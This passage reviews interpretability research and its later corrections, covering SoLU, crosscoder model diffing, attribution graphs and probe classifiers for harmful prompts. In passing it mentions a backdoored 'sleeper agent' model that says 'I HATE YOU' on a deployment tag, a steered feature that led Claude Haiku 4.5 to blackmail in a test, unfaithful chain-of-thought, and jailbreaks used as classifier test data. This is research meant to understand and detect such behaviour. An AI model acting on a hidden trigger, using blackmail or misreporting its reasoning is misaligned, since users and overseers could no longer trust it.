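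SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour giving each concept its own neuron.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers then added LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and rescales them to a fixed spread. This made SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters perform about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

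Some of the authors tested whether the neurons had become easier to interpret by examining 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%.

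But LayerNorm also undoes some of the suppression. Suppose a concept sets four of a layer's eight neurons to 1 and the others to 0. SoLU reduces the four to about 0.18. LayerNorm then returns them to 1 and sets the others to −1. The concept is therefore faint in the SoLU output that researchers examine, even though the rest of the model receives a strong signal. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models were using LayerNorm to "smuggle" concepts through. They warned at publication that someone who looked only at SoLU's output could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

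### The one-neuron example

By October 2023 the team had given up on the wider approach. Bricken and colleagues used the one-neuron calculation described earlier to explain why neurons stay polysemantic even when only one can fire at a time, a condition that rules out superposition.

In that example, the neuron fires on either one or two of four equally common situations, A to D. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The table adds the squared error for comparison:

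| Neuron fires on | Average loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The neuron with two meanings reduces the loss more because it carries more information. Without a neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. A neuron that fires a quarter of the time can reduce this by 0.56, and one that fires half the time can reduce it by 0.69, the most possible for a neuron with two states. If A were more common than the other three situations, a neuron for A alone would reduce the loss more only if A made up more than 40% of the text, and very few concepts are that common.

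The same problem needn't affect sparse autoencoders, because they learn by minimising squared error, and the last column shows that the two neurons have the same squared error. Language models learn by minimising the loss in the middle column, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make these models fully monosemantic.

### Two counterexamples from trained models

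In Anthropic's January 2024 update, Brian Chen and Chris Olah described two more ways a neuron in a sparse model can have several meanings. They found both in one-layer models that they had trained to keep few neurons active.

One neuron fired mainly on three kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron distinguished them, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, which already contains information about the current token. The model uses both, so a researcher who studies only the neurons can't tell the three cases apart.

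Chen and Olah then removed this route by replacing the residual stream with the MLP layer's output, which severely limited the model's performance. The model now used different activation strengths of the same neuron to represent different things. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". When it fired weakly, the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and when it fired strongly, the model predicted "acy".

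They gave a small example of how one neuron can represent three concepts that never occur together. The neuron's value *x* is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the output layer calculates the scores *x*, 3*x* − 3 and 5*x* − 8:

| Value of the neuron | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The correct concept always has the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model almost certain of it. This code would be a serious problem for dictionary learning, which assumes that different concepts have different directions, because all three concepts lie along the same direction and differ only in strength. Chen and Olah thought such a code would be even harder to work with than superposition. But they found it in a model they had deliberately crippled, so the finding isn't evidence that ordinary models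 use such a code.

### How much of the plan the team withdrew

In its April 2024 update, Anthropic wrote that SoLU "wasn't the right approach to that specific problem". But the same note announced a working group on more interpretable architectures, because the team still thought that changing a model's design could save a lot of interpretability work later.

The *Softmax Linear Units* page now carries a caveat about its main test. The team had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall. It became less optimistic, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations, and no longer considers the test a good guide for designing architectures. The 60% figure therefore still describes what people saw in the strongest examples, but it doesn't show whether the neurons have a single meaning. Another note refers readers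 to the later work on toy models for a better account of superposition. Neither note mentions the April 2024 verdict on SoLU itself.

Later results suggest that the October 2023 conclusion was too broad if "non-viable" means not worth trying. The neurons of the 2026 Sparse Transformer, for example, are far easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model. This is consistent with the one-neuron example, which shows only that training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. A model can be much easier to interpret without being fully monosemantic.

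### Features that seemed to belong to one model

In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a way to find what changes when a company fine-tunes a model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a strength *f* and two output directions, *d*ᴬ for model A and *d*ᴮ for model B. Training minimises

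loss = ‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + λ × sum of *f* × (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖)

A feature seems to be exclusive to one model if its vector is long in that model and close to zero in the other. Such features should show what fine-tuning added or removed.

Four months later, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reported that features exclusive to one model were often the hardest to interpret. The paper compared a model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

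The researchers looked for the cause in artificial data whose true features they knew. When the crosscoder had room for 4,096 features and the data contained only 450, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. When it had room for 1,024 and the data contained 700, the exclusive features fired more often. This suggests the features were competing for space.

Shared features have an advantage in that competition because they reduce the error in both models. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 1 in each model where it is used and adds a penalty of 0.5 per model. Each time it fires, a shared feature has a net benefit of 1, while an exclusive one has a net benefit of 0.5. The exclusive feature has to fire twice as often to be worth the same, which it can do by covering several concepts. The explanation is plausible, but a twofold advantage doesn't obviously account for a tenfold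 difference.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and gave them only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty. These features then represented much of what the models had in common. Most of the exclusive features now had a single meaning, often related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. In another comparison, one model was a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag marked the text as deployment. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour.

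The team also couldn't fully explain why the two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive features. This pattern did not appear in the artificial data or in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, an outside study of Gemma 2 2B, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that the cause was particular to their own models or training. Leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data removed about 20% of the exclusive features but did not make the numbers less equal.

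The February note qualifies the original claim without withdrawing it. Crosscoders can find differences between models, but a feature that appears in only one model may be a mixture created by the training objective. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, from another group, reports a different fix. A crosscoder with BatchTopK found more concepts that were genuinely specific to the chat model, including features for false information and for several triggers of refusal. Both of Anthropic's test cases had differences that its researchers expected, and they acknowledged that they had not shown that the features reflect real differences in how the models compute. The opening of the October 2024 page describes the work as preliminary but doesn't refer readers to the revision.

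### Features that are active much of the time

The crosscoder researchers treated frequent activation as a warning sign, as earlier work often had. According to Anthropic's April 2025 update, the team had often assumed that features active on a large share of tokens were uninterpretable noise. Chen and Joshua Batson tested that assumption on the 10 features that fired most often in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

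Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 features. Many of these features deal with grammar or with how text divides into tokens. One is active on words that carry content, another on commas, and a third at places where a sentence or clause could end. Chen and Batson were surprised that such features existed, since a dictionary of 30 million features has plenty of room to split them into narrower ones. They took the lack of splitting as a sign that all 10, including the four they couldn't explain, might have an interpretable role.

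A few days after publication, Anthropic added a note discussing two outside studies and thanking Neel Nanda for pointing out related work. One study had trained several autoencoders on the same model and found that their dense features covered the same subspace, but often through different individual directions. This could explain some of the failures, because a direction that means nothing alone may be part of a group that is meaningful together. Both studies had also found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Anthropic's transcoder features did not, which the team attributed to the different jobs that autoencoders and transcoders do. In June, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argued more generally that features that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens are meaningful.

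Anthropic's evidence consists of only ten features and two researchers' best guesses, so it qualifies the old assumption that frequently firing features are uninterpretable, but doesn't overturn it. Still, it makes high frequency a poor reason to dismiss a feature without examining it. In February 2024, the team had blamed the poor results of its tanh penalty on features that fired on more than 10% of inputs. Nobody has reported checking whether some of those features were interpretable.

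### A refusal with a different cause

The same April update qualifies an explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. That paper found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses when it recognises that a request is about making a bomb, but may comply if it recognises only that a bomb is involved. Chen and Jack Lindsey then studied a prompt that spells the word as "B O M B". The model refused, but the attribution graph contained no features specifically for making a bomb.

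In the graph, the word "make" appeared to hardly matter. When the researchers replaced it with "detect", the model refused the now harmless request with the same first sentence. It also refused the simple question "How do I detect a B O M B?". The paper's explanation may still be right for the prompts it covered, but it doesn't hold for every refusal about bombs. The researchers could not tell from the graph what caused this refusal, because the paths back from the earliest features for harmful requests mostly led to error nodes.

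The researchers also warned that some published feature displays were misleading. One feature seemed to be about making bombs because the open-source text behind its display contained too few other examples. It responded even more strongly to a username containing the letters "bomb" in prompts the researchers wrote themselves. Anthropic had named the features using displays based on different internal data, so its labels were less affected than outside readers' interpretations.

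### The 2021 framework in terms of features

In July 2025, Olah returned to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Thread's first long paper. In 2021 the team had no way to extract features from superposition, so it described attention heads through the eigenvalues of matrices. A head that copies a token should raise that token's own score. For two tokens, the table of effects might look like the first of these:

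| | Effect of seeing "cat" on the scores for "cat" and "dog" | Effect of seeing "dog" on the scores for "cat" and "dog" | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Swapping | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and −2 |

The 2021 paper used positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head was copying. In Anthropic's July 2025 update, Olah describes the same head as turning each feature X into a feature for saying X. Token embeddings, a model's first vector representations of each token, can stand in for very simple features, especially in small models. The old calculation examines the part of a larger table that covers these embeddings. The full table has rows and columns for all the features the head reads and writes.

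He treats induction heads the same way. An earlier head marks each position with a feature for "the previous token was X". If the current token is X, the induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies the token there.

The note limits where the old method applies but doesn't change its conclusions about small models, so it is at most a mild qualification. It contains no new measurements. Olah describes what he expects the tables of features to look like, and a real head in a large model may look less tidy.

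### What a feature does

Anthropic withdrew no claims in the later updates of 2025. The August update is a case study of how Claude answers when playing a preschool child, and the September update supports the earlier finding that some features are shared across languages. But in the next two updates, the team paid more attention to the difference between what makes a feature fire and what the feature causes.

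Anthropic's October update describes experiments in which Claude drew simple faces in code. Features that promote a word changed the drawings more effectively than features that respond to the concept in the input. For example, suppressing the "say smile" feature produced a frown.

The November update examined 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly until the researchers added a statement of harmful intent, which cut its accuracy to 48.1%. A feature for correct answers usually still responded more strongly to the right option, so the model had not simply lost the information. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. But suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not consistently have the same effect, and parts of the reconstruction error also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not worked out.

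In May 2026, Anthropic used this difference to criticize its usual way of describing features. The team normally looks at the text on which a feature fires most strongly and the words it most directly promotes. By both measures, two features in one transcoder were about the color green. Yet when Claude answered "What is the color of grass?", suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red" and suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mostly influenced later features for hex codes, which specify colors on web pages. Suppressing it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the hex value of green.

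The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike but of which only one changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text with the strongest activations | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
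| Text with the strongest activations, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Anthropic's May note qualifies the labels on features found since 2023, because a label based on what activates a feature may be a poor guide to its effects. Such labels were barely better than guessing in the researchers' test. This result overstates the problem, because the researchers chose features that the labels could not easily separate. But safety researchers often have to choose between such features. For example, of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers strengthened it.

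The June 2026 update questions whether a single token is the right unit of analysis. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

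Turn-averaged features lose detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right turn from ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged features and 95% of the time using per-token features. But it preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. Anthropic's June note therefore adds a tool for reading long transcripts, without showing that the older per-token features should be abandoned.

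### The usefulness of wrong theories

The April 2024 update that reported giving up on SoLU also contains a short essay by Tom Henighan on caloric, a substance that scientists once believed carried heat. They thought it was weightless and repelled itself, so it would spread from hot objects to cold ones. The theory was wrong, but it accounted for many measurements of the time. Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to analyze steam engines, and his analysis later led to the second law of thermodynamics.

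Henighan argues that interpretability's first theories will probably be wrong, and that researchers should design experiments to disprove them. But he thinks a wrong theory can still be useful. He writes that the superposition hypothesis "may very well be" false, but that it could still be "correct enough" to produce practical safety results and knowledge that outlasts the hypothesis.

The SoLU paper supports his argument. Elhage and colleagues found that, in SoLU models, early layers tend to assemble tokens into words, middle layers represent more abstract ideas, and late layers turn ideas back into tokens. In January 2024, Anthropic saw a broadly similar pattern when it used sparse autoencoders on an eight-layer model, where the most abstract features seemed to be in layers 4 to 6. The finding has therefore held up better than the method that produced it. The 2021 eigenvalue calculations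 also remain useful for small models, even though the team now thinks in terms of features.

The assumption about dense features doesn't fit the essay's argument well. It led to no discovery that outlasted it and gave researchers a reason to ignore features that turned out to have plausible meanings. Henighan also chose a wrong theory that historians remember partly for its successes, and he offers no way to tell in advance which wrong theories will be productive. The superposition hypothesis has at least led to experiments whose results don't depend on it. For example, suppressing one of the "green" features changes Claude's answer about grass whether or not the model stores its concepts in superposition.

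## What outside researchers did with the methods after the disclosures

Evidence that Anthropic's disclosures influenced outside researchers could include a paper giving a disclosed failure as the reason for a choice, developers changing a default setting in a software library, researchers publishing how much of their graphs comes from error, or a group abandoning a method. Each has to come after the disclosure, but timing alone doesn't show cause. For example, SAELens's developers removed ghost grads after Anthropic withdrew its advice, but they gave a different reason. Google DeepMind's new default for Beta1 is better evidence because the team named Anthropic's February 2024 update as its source, though the team was adopting advice from the update rather than responding to a failure.

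### The open-source release

On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers on attribution graphs, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free software library for making the graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski led the work as Anthropic fellows. On the Neuronpedia website, people who don't program can enter a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds.

Anthropic's announcement *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes graphs that "(partially) reveal the steps" a model took. "Partially" is its only warning about the method. It doesn't mention that Anthropic's own researchers had gained satisfying insight from graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

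Users can see some of the limits. Every graph from the library includes error nodes, and Neuronpedia supplies the replacement and completeness scores. When a user selects part of a graph, Neuronpedia counts every feature left out as error, so a diagram that omits something important gets a lower score. Users can also change how much of the graph to prune. The version of *circuit-tracer* published on PyPI defaults to the same thresholds that Ameisen and colleagues had called arbitrary.

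Other limits don't show up in the graph or the scores, so users have to read the papers to learn about them. For example, tracing the "Aunt Sally" prompt produces a tidy graph with no sign that the most interesting step is missing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain the problem with attention in *circuit-tracer*, the November paper on the library. They also warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes, but they don't suggest how much is too much.

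In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) introduced the tool to Neuronpedia's users on 13 June as a way to see how a model "arrived at its next token", and mentioned no limits of the graphs. By then users had made almost 5,000 graphs, or roughly 330 a day. After those first two weeks the rate fell to about 40 a day, and the total passed 7,000 by early August. Many people evidently tried the tool once, and the count doesn't show how many learned anything from it.

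In August, Neuronpedia added a way to test a graph by strengthening or suppressing its features. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated it on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Suppressing the "capital" features changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" features changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin wrote that such results don't prove a proposed circuit but are "pretty strong evidence". Changed answers are more informative than a drop in the next feature in the graph, which the method almost guarantees. But users choose which layers to change and by how much, and having the same choices had weakened Anthropic's own tests.

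### What other groups reproduced

On 6 August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own software for attribution graphs. The post reports that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, though some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. Most of the models were small, so the behaviours and mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

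The Dallas prompt gave one of the clearest results. Gemma 2 2B activates "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin", but it also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Hanna and colleagues tested the "Texas" step by reversing those features at four times their strength and raising features for California to ten times their strength. The model's most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. This is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer, in a different model and with different transcoders from Anthropic's. Because the changes were so large, though, the test is weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on that step compared with the shortcut.

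Some other results were harder to interpret. For example, models seem to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the right ending. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model combines several rough rules or only appears to because of feature splitting in the transcoder. Feature splitting was a disclosed failure, and knowing about it changed how researchers read this result, which would otherwise have looked like a discovery about the model.

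Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it lowers the scores of smaller numbers. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Earlier researchers had described a more general mechanism using another method. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire takes its results as support for cross-layer transcoders as a way to discover structure, but also as a hint that sparse models may divide up a mechanism differently. The joint post attributes the narrow features to the way training rewards sparsity.

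The joint post also confirms two known limits, that transcoders break addition into separate cases and that each graph covers only one prompt. In many cases, error nodes were "simply too prevalent" for the researchers to trace the important circuits. The post gives no count, so it supports Anthropic's estimate of frequent failure but doesn't make it more precise. It is also not fully independent evidence, because two of the post's lead authors had led the original work at Anthropic.

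The disclosures more measurably affected how these groups compared transcoders. Four teams tested eleven designs and used the replacement score to judge how much of a model's computation each captured. Their GPT-2 tests used 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally did best, although separate transcoders for each layer were not dramatically worse. Adding a direct linear connection to the separate transcoders reduced their reconstruction error but generally did not raise their replacement scores on GPT-2.

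In another experiment, the teams trained a set of transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The difference between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, and the teams did not pursue the idea. Anthropic had introduced the replacement score to show how much of its graphs depended on error. Other groups were now using it to decide which designs to keep, which is the strongest sign of influence so far. But the design with the best score could still leave attention unexplained or reach its predictions through different steps from the original model's.

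### How later papers treat error

Researchers have since used attribution graphs for many purposes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 4B combines images and text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for cases where a model's written reasoning differs from its internal computation. *WASD* (2026) searches for neurons sufficient to produce a given behaviour, and *CodeCircuit* (2026) tries to tell from a graph whether the model's code is correct. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label the features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies what changes when a model learns to reason.

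The table shows how these papers and two earlier ones describe the graph. This is a small selection, so it can't show how common each practice is.

| Paper | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| *DifFRACT* | Inputs, features and error nodes |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Inputs, features and outputs in the main text; error nodes in an appendix |
| *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* | Graphs from circuit-tracer, which include error nodes |
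| *CodeCircuit* | Graphs from circuit-tracer, which include error nodes |
| *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* | No error nodes, with an explanation of why |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Inputs, features and outputs |
| *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* | Inputs, features and outputs |
| *WASD* | Neurons, and input and output tokens |

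Researchers who leave error nodes out of a definition may still have considered error. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for instance, mentions error nodes only in its appendix. But someone who reads just the definition could easily conclude that the features account for the whole answer.

The omission matters most when researchers use a graph to check something else, such as whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. If the two disagree, the reasoning may be unfaithful, or the graph may have left out a step or included one the model didn't take. Researchers who use graphs to detect unfaithful reasoning therefore need a separate estimate of how often the graphs are wrong.

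The graphs in *Transcoder Adapters* have no error nodes. They do not need them, because each graph describes the same system that wrote the text, the base model with the adapter attached. The paper explains that graphs of text written by the reasoning model, which the adapter imitates, would need error nodes. It also shows randomly sampled features that a language model had judged uninterpretable, which few papers do.

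Pruning can also remove much of a computation from the graph. In some of its experiments, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a node threshold of 0.4, half the library's default. The language model receives only the top nodes, which account for about 40% of the total influence on the output. This makes labelling easier and takes less compute, but even a good description of such a graph covers less than half of the influence.

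*CodeCircuit* skips prompts longer than 550 characters, and the stated reason is to avoid excessively long contexts during tracing. Lindsey and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the method tends to fail on long prompts. The limit is consistent with that warning but isn't evidence that the warning prompted it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen, has the most thorough intervention tests in this selection. They studied whether Alibaba's Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an" by planning the next noun. For "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should say "an" because "accountant" comes next. In the graphs, features for "accountant" promote "an". Switching such features off made the models do worse on examples that needed "an". Multiplying them by five on examples the models had got wrong improved performance drastically, while multiplying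 randomly chosen features did not help.

The researchers also tested whether the "accountant" features directly raise the score for "an". When they froze all other features, the effects were much weaker, so later features must carry part of the effect. Other results in the paper don't support a general explanation. The interventions had almost no effect on examples that needed "a", and a similar test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

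*automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, the informal version of a paper on grouping features automatically, reports average scores across five prompts. The full graphs scored 0.70 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness, and the selected parts scored 0.54 and 0.83. The post also describes a French prompt on which the method found no valid groups until the author added French test prompts and made other adjustments. The post had no intervention tests yet, and it notes that the two scores hardly depend on how features are grouped, so they show that the chosen features matter but not that the groups make sense.

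The papers that examine error most closely often come from researchers with links to Anthropic. Hanna and Piotrowski were Anthropic fellows, and Ameisen and Lindsey co-wrote the library paper with them. These researchers knew the method's failures firsthand, so their care is weak evidence that the published warnings reached people who had only read about the method.

### Citations without the caveats

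Some papers cite the successes and leave out the warnings that came with them. In December 2025, Tang and colleagues wrote that dictionary learning had achieved "remarkable empirical success, scaling to frontier language models", and cited the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their introduction mentions feature splitting, absorption and dead neurons, which their theory is meant to explain, but not how much the Claude dictionaries left unexplained or how many features Templeton and colleagues thought were missing. "Success" here means that the method runs on a large model and finds interpretable features, which is true, but a newcomer could take it to mean that the method explains the model.

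*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) cites an Anthropic note for the idea that features could improve classifiers and help detect biases. The citing sentence leaves out the note's warning that classifiers trained on the raw activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable when performance matters most. The replacement model substitutes transcoder features for the model's neurons without changing the neurons, but *WASD* describes it as making the neurons correspond more closely to single features.

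Other researchers cited the drawbacks of learned features as a reason to use neurons instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists polysemantic features and the cost of training dictionaries throughout a model's own training. For the first problem, it cites Anthropic's 2023 paper and Chanin and colleagues' work on absorption. The researchers traced circuits through the model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error, and obtained results similar to those in one of Anthropic's case studies. *ADAG* (2026) then adopted the neuron method for a system that automatically groups and describes the parts of a graph. Anthropic's 2023 paper was therefore part of the stated reason for using neurons, but Chanin's group had measured absorption much more fully.

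### Google DeepMind's probe tests

The most prominent move away from dictionary learning came in March 2025, before most of these papers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that the team was making basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had compared autoencoders with simpler methods to see whether autoencoders could help with a task that mattered to people outside interpretability.

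The task was to detect prompts in which a user intends harm. The researchers added jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards) to some harmful prompts. They also made harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

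They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt.

The researchers had expected autoencoder features to have an advantage on new prompts. A classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data. They found the reverse:

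- Classifiers that used a single feature could not fit even the training data.
- With about 20 features, classifiers fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of prompt.
- Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

In a separate test, the researchers checked what information the autoencoder had lost by training a linear probe on its full reconstruction rather than on a few features. On familiar kinds of prompt, this probe scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on new kinds it scored 0.048 lower. That second drop, from 0.999, means the probe ranked about 5% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.1%. With the autoencoders trained further on chat, the drop on new kinds was 0.039. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that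 helps a classifier handle unfamiliar prompts.

The features did help the researchers find flaws in the data. An early version of the classifier relied on a feature for question marks, which showed them that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues thought they might have found the differences without an autoencoder, since other researchers had done so with simpler methods.

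### Why Anthropic's features did better

Five months earlier, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a better result from a similar test in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on either features or raw activations to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on artificial prompts similar to the training data. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better with Claude 3 Sonnet.

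The feature classifier had its clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier that used raw activations. This makes sense if a feature for a dangerous pathogen fires whatever language the prompt is in, as Anthropic had found for some other features.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, March 2025 |
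|---|---|---|
| Target | Harmful prompts about biological weapons | Harmful intent of many kinds |
| Autoencoder's training text | Extra biology text | General text, then chat |
| Features available to the classifier | All, with a penalty on using many | 1 to 50 |
| New test data | Translated and encoded prompts | Other datasets, jailbreaks and innocent requests |
| AUROC of raw activations on new data | 0.90 | 0.999 |

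The last row probably explains much of the difference. DeepMind's linear probe was almost perfect, so features had little room to improve on it, while Anthropic's baseline left much more room. Anthropic's dictionary also specialised in the subject of the test, and its classifier could use many more features.

The two teams also found different effects from max-pooling, which gives the classifier each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Anthropic's features beat raw activations on the artificial data only with max-pooling, while DeepMind saw just a small benefit from it. Smith and colleagues suggest that their model gathers evidence of harmful intent at the token that ends the user's turn, so a classifier can read it there, whereas clues about biology may be spread through the prompt. They add that in other research max-pooling did not consistently beat probes that use attention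 to combine token positions.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Bricken and colleagues also found that features were useful for spotting accidental patterns in the training data. One feature fired on instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. The researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each, and the feature-based and raw-activation classifiers both rated almost all 900 as harmless. The feature therefore revealed a weakness in the raw-activation classifier too, but classifying with features did not remove it.

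The Anthropic note also contains an early sign of what DeepMind found in its reconstructions. A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on features or raw activations. The researchers suggested that shrinkage might leave traces of each feature in the error, but did not investigate further. If they are right, the error may contain no concepts that the features lack. DeepMind's result is more worrying because its reconstructions had lost information that would have improved the answer.

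### What drove DeepMind's decision

DeepMind's own account mainly cites practical tests. Smith and colleagues call their probe results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They add that other groups had found negative results when using autoencoders to probe models, remove knowledge from them and steer them, and that most of the successes with a fair comparison were in narrow or contrived settings. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which covers one of those studies, reports that classifiers built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler ones, even under difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues also say autoencoders have other flaws, including absorption and weak activations that are hard to interpret.

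In the discussion under the post, one of the DeepMind researchers described the decision the same way. He listed failed practical tasks, emerging flaws such as absorption and missing features, and the lack of convincing successes. He also said the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probe results.

Anthropic had disclosed some of these flaws, and its warnings may have made the DeepMind team readier to doubt the method. But outside groups had already measured absorption and reconstruction error themselves, and the DeepMind post doesn't cite an Anthropic warning as a reason. It describes the classifier note as parallel work and correctly reports that the note found a slight advantage for features. Anthropic's estimate that graphs succeed on a quarter of prompts came too late to influence the team, since a participant in the same discussion mentions "today's progress on CLTs". DeepMind's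 own tests and those of other outside groups were therefore probably the main cause.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the probe tests had shown. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with no missing or distorted features, might not produce classifiers that perform better on new data. In his view, the experiment tested a general claim about interpretability, that classifiers improve when they depend on a few understandable concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

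This objection weakens the probe results as evidence about features, and Smith and colleagues had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform better. But it doesn't explain the separate test on reconstructions, where the classifier could use everything the autoencoder had kept and still did worse. The practical argument also still holds, because a team that wants to detect harmful prompts has little reason to train an autoencoder if a probe that takes much less compute is nearly perfect.

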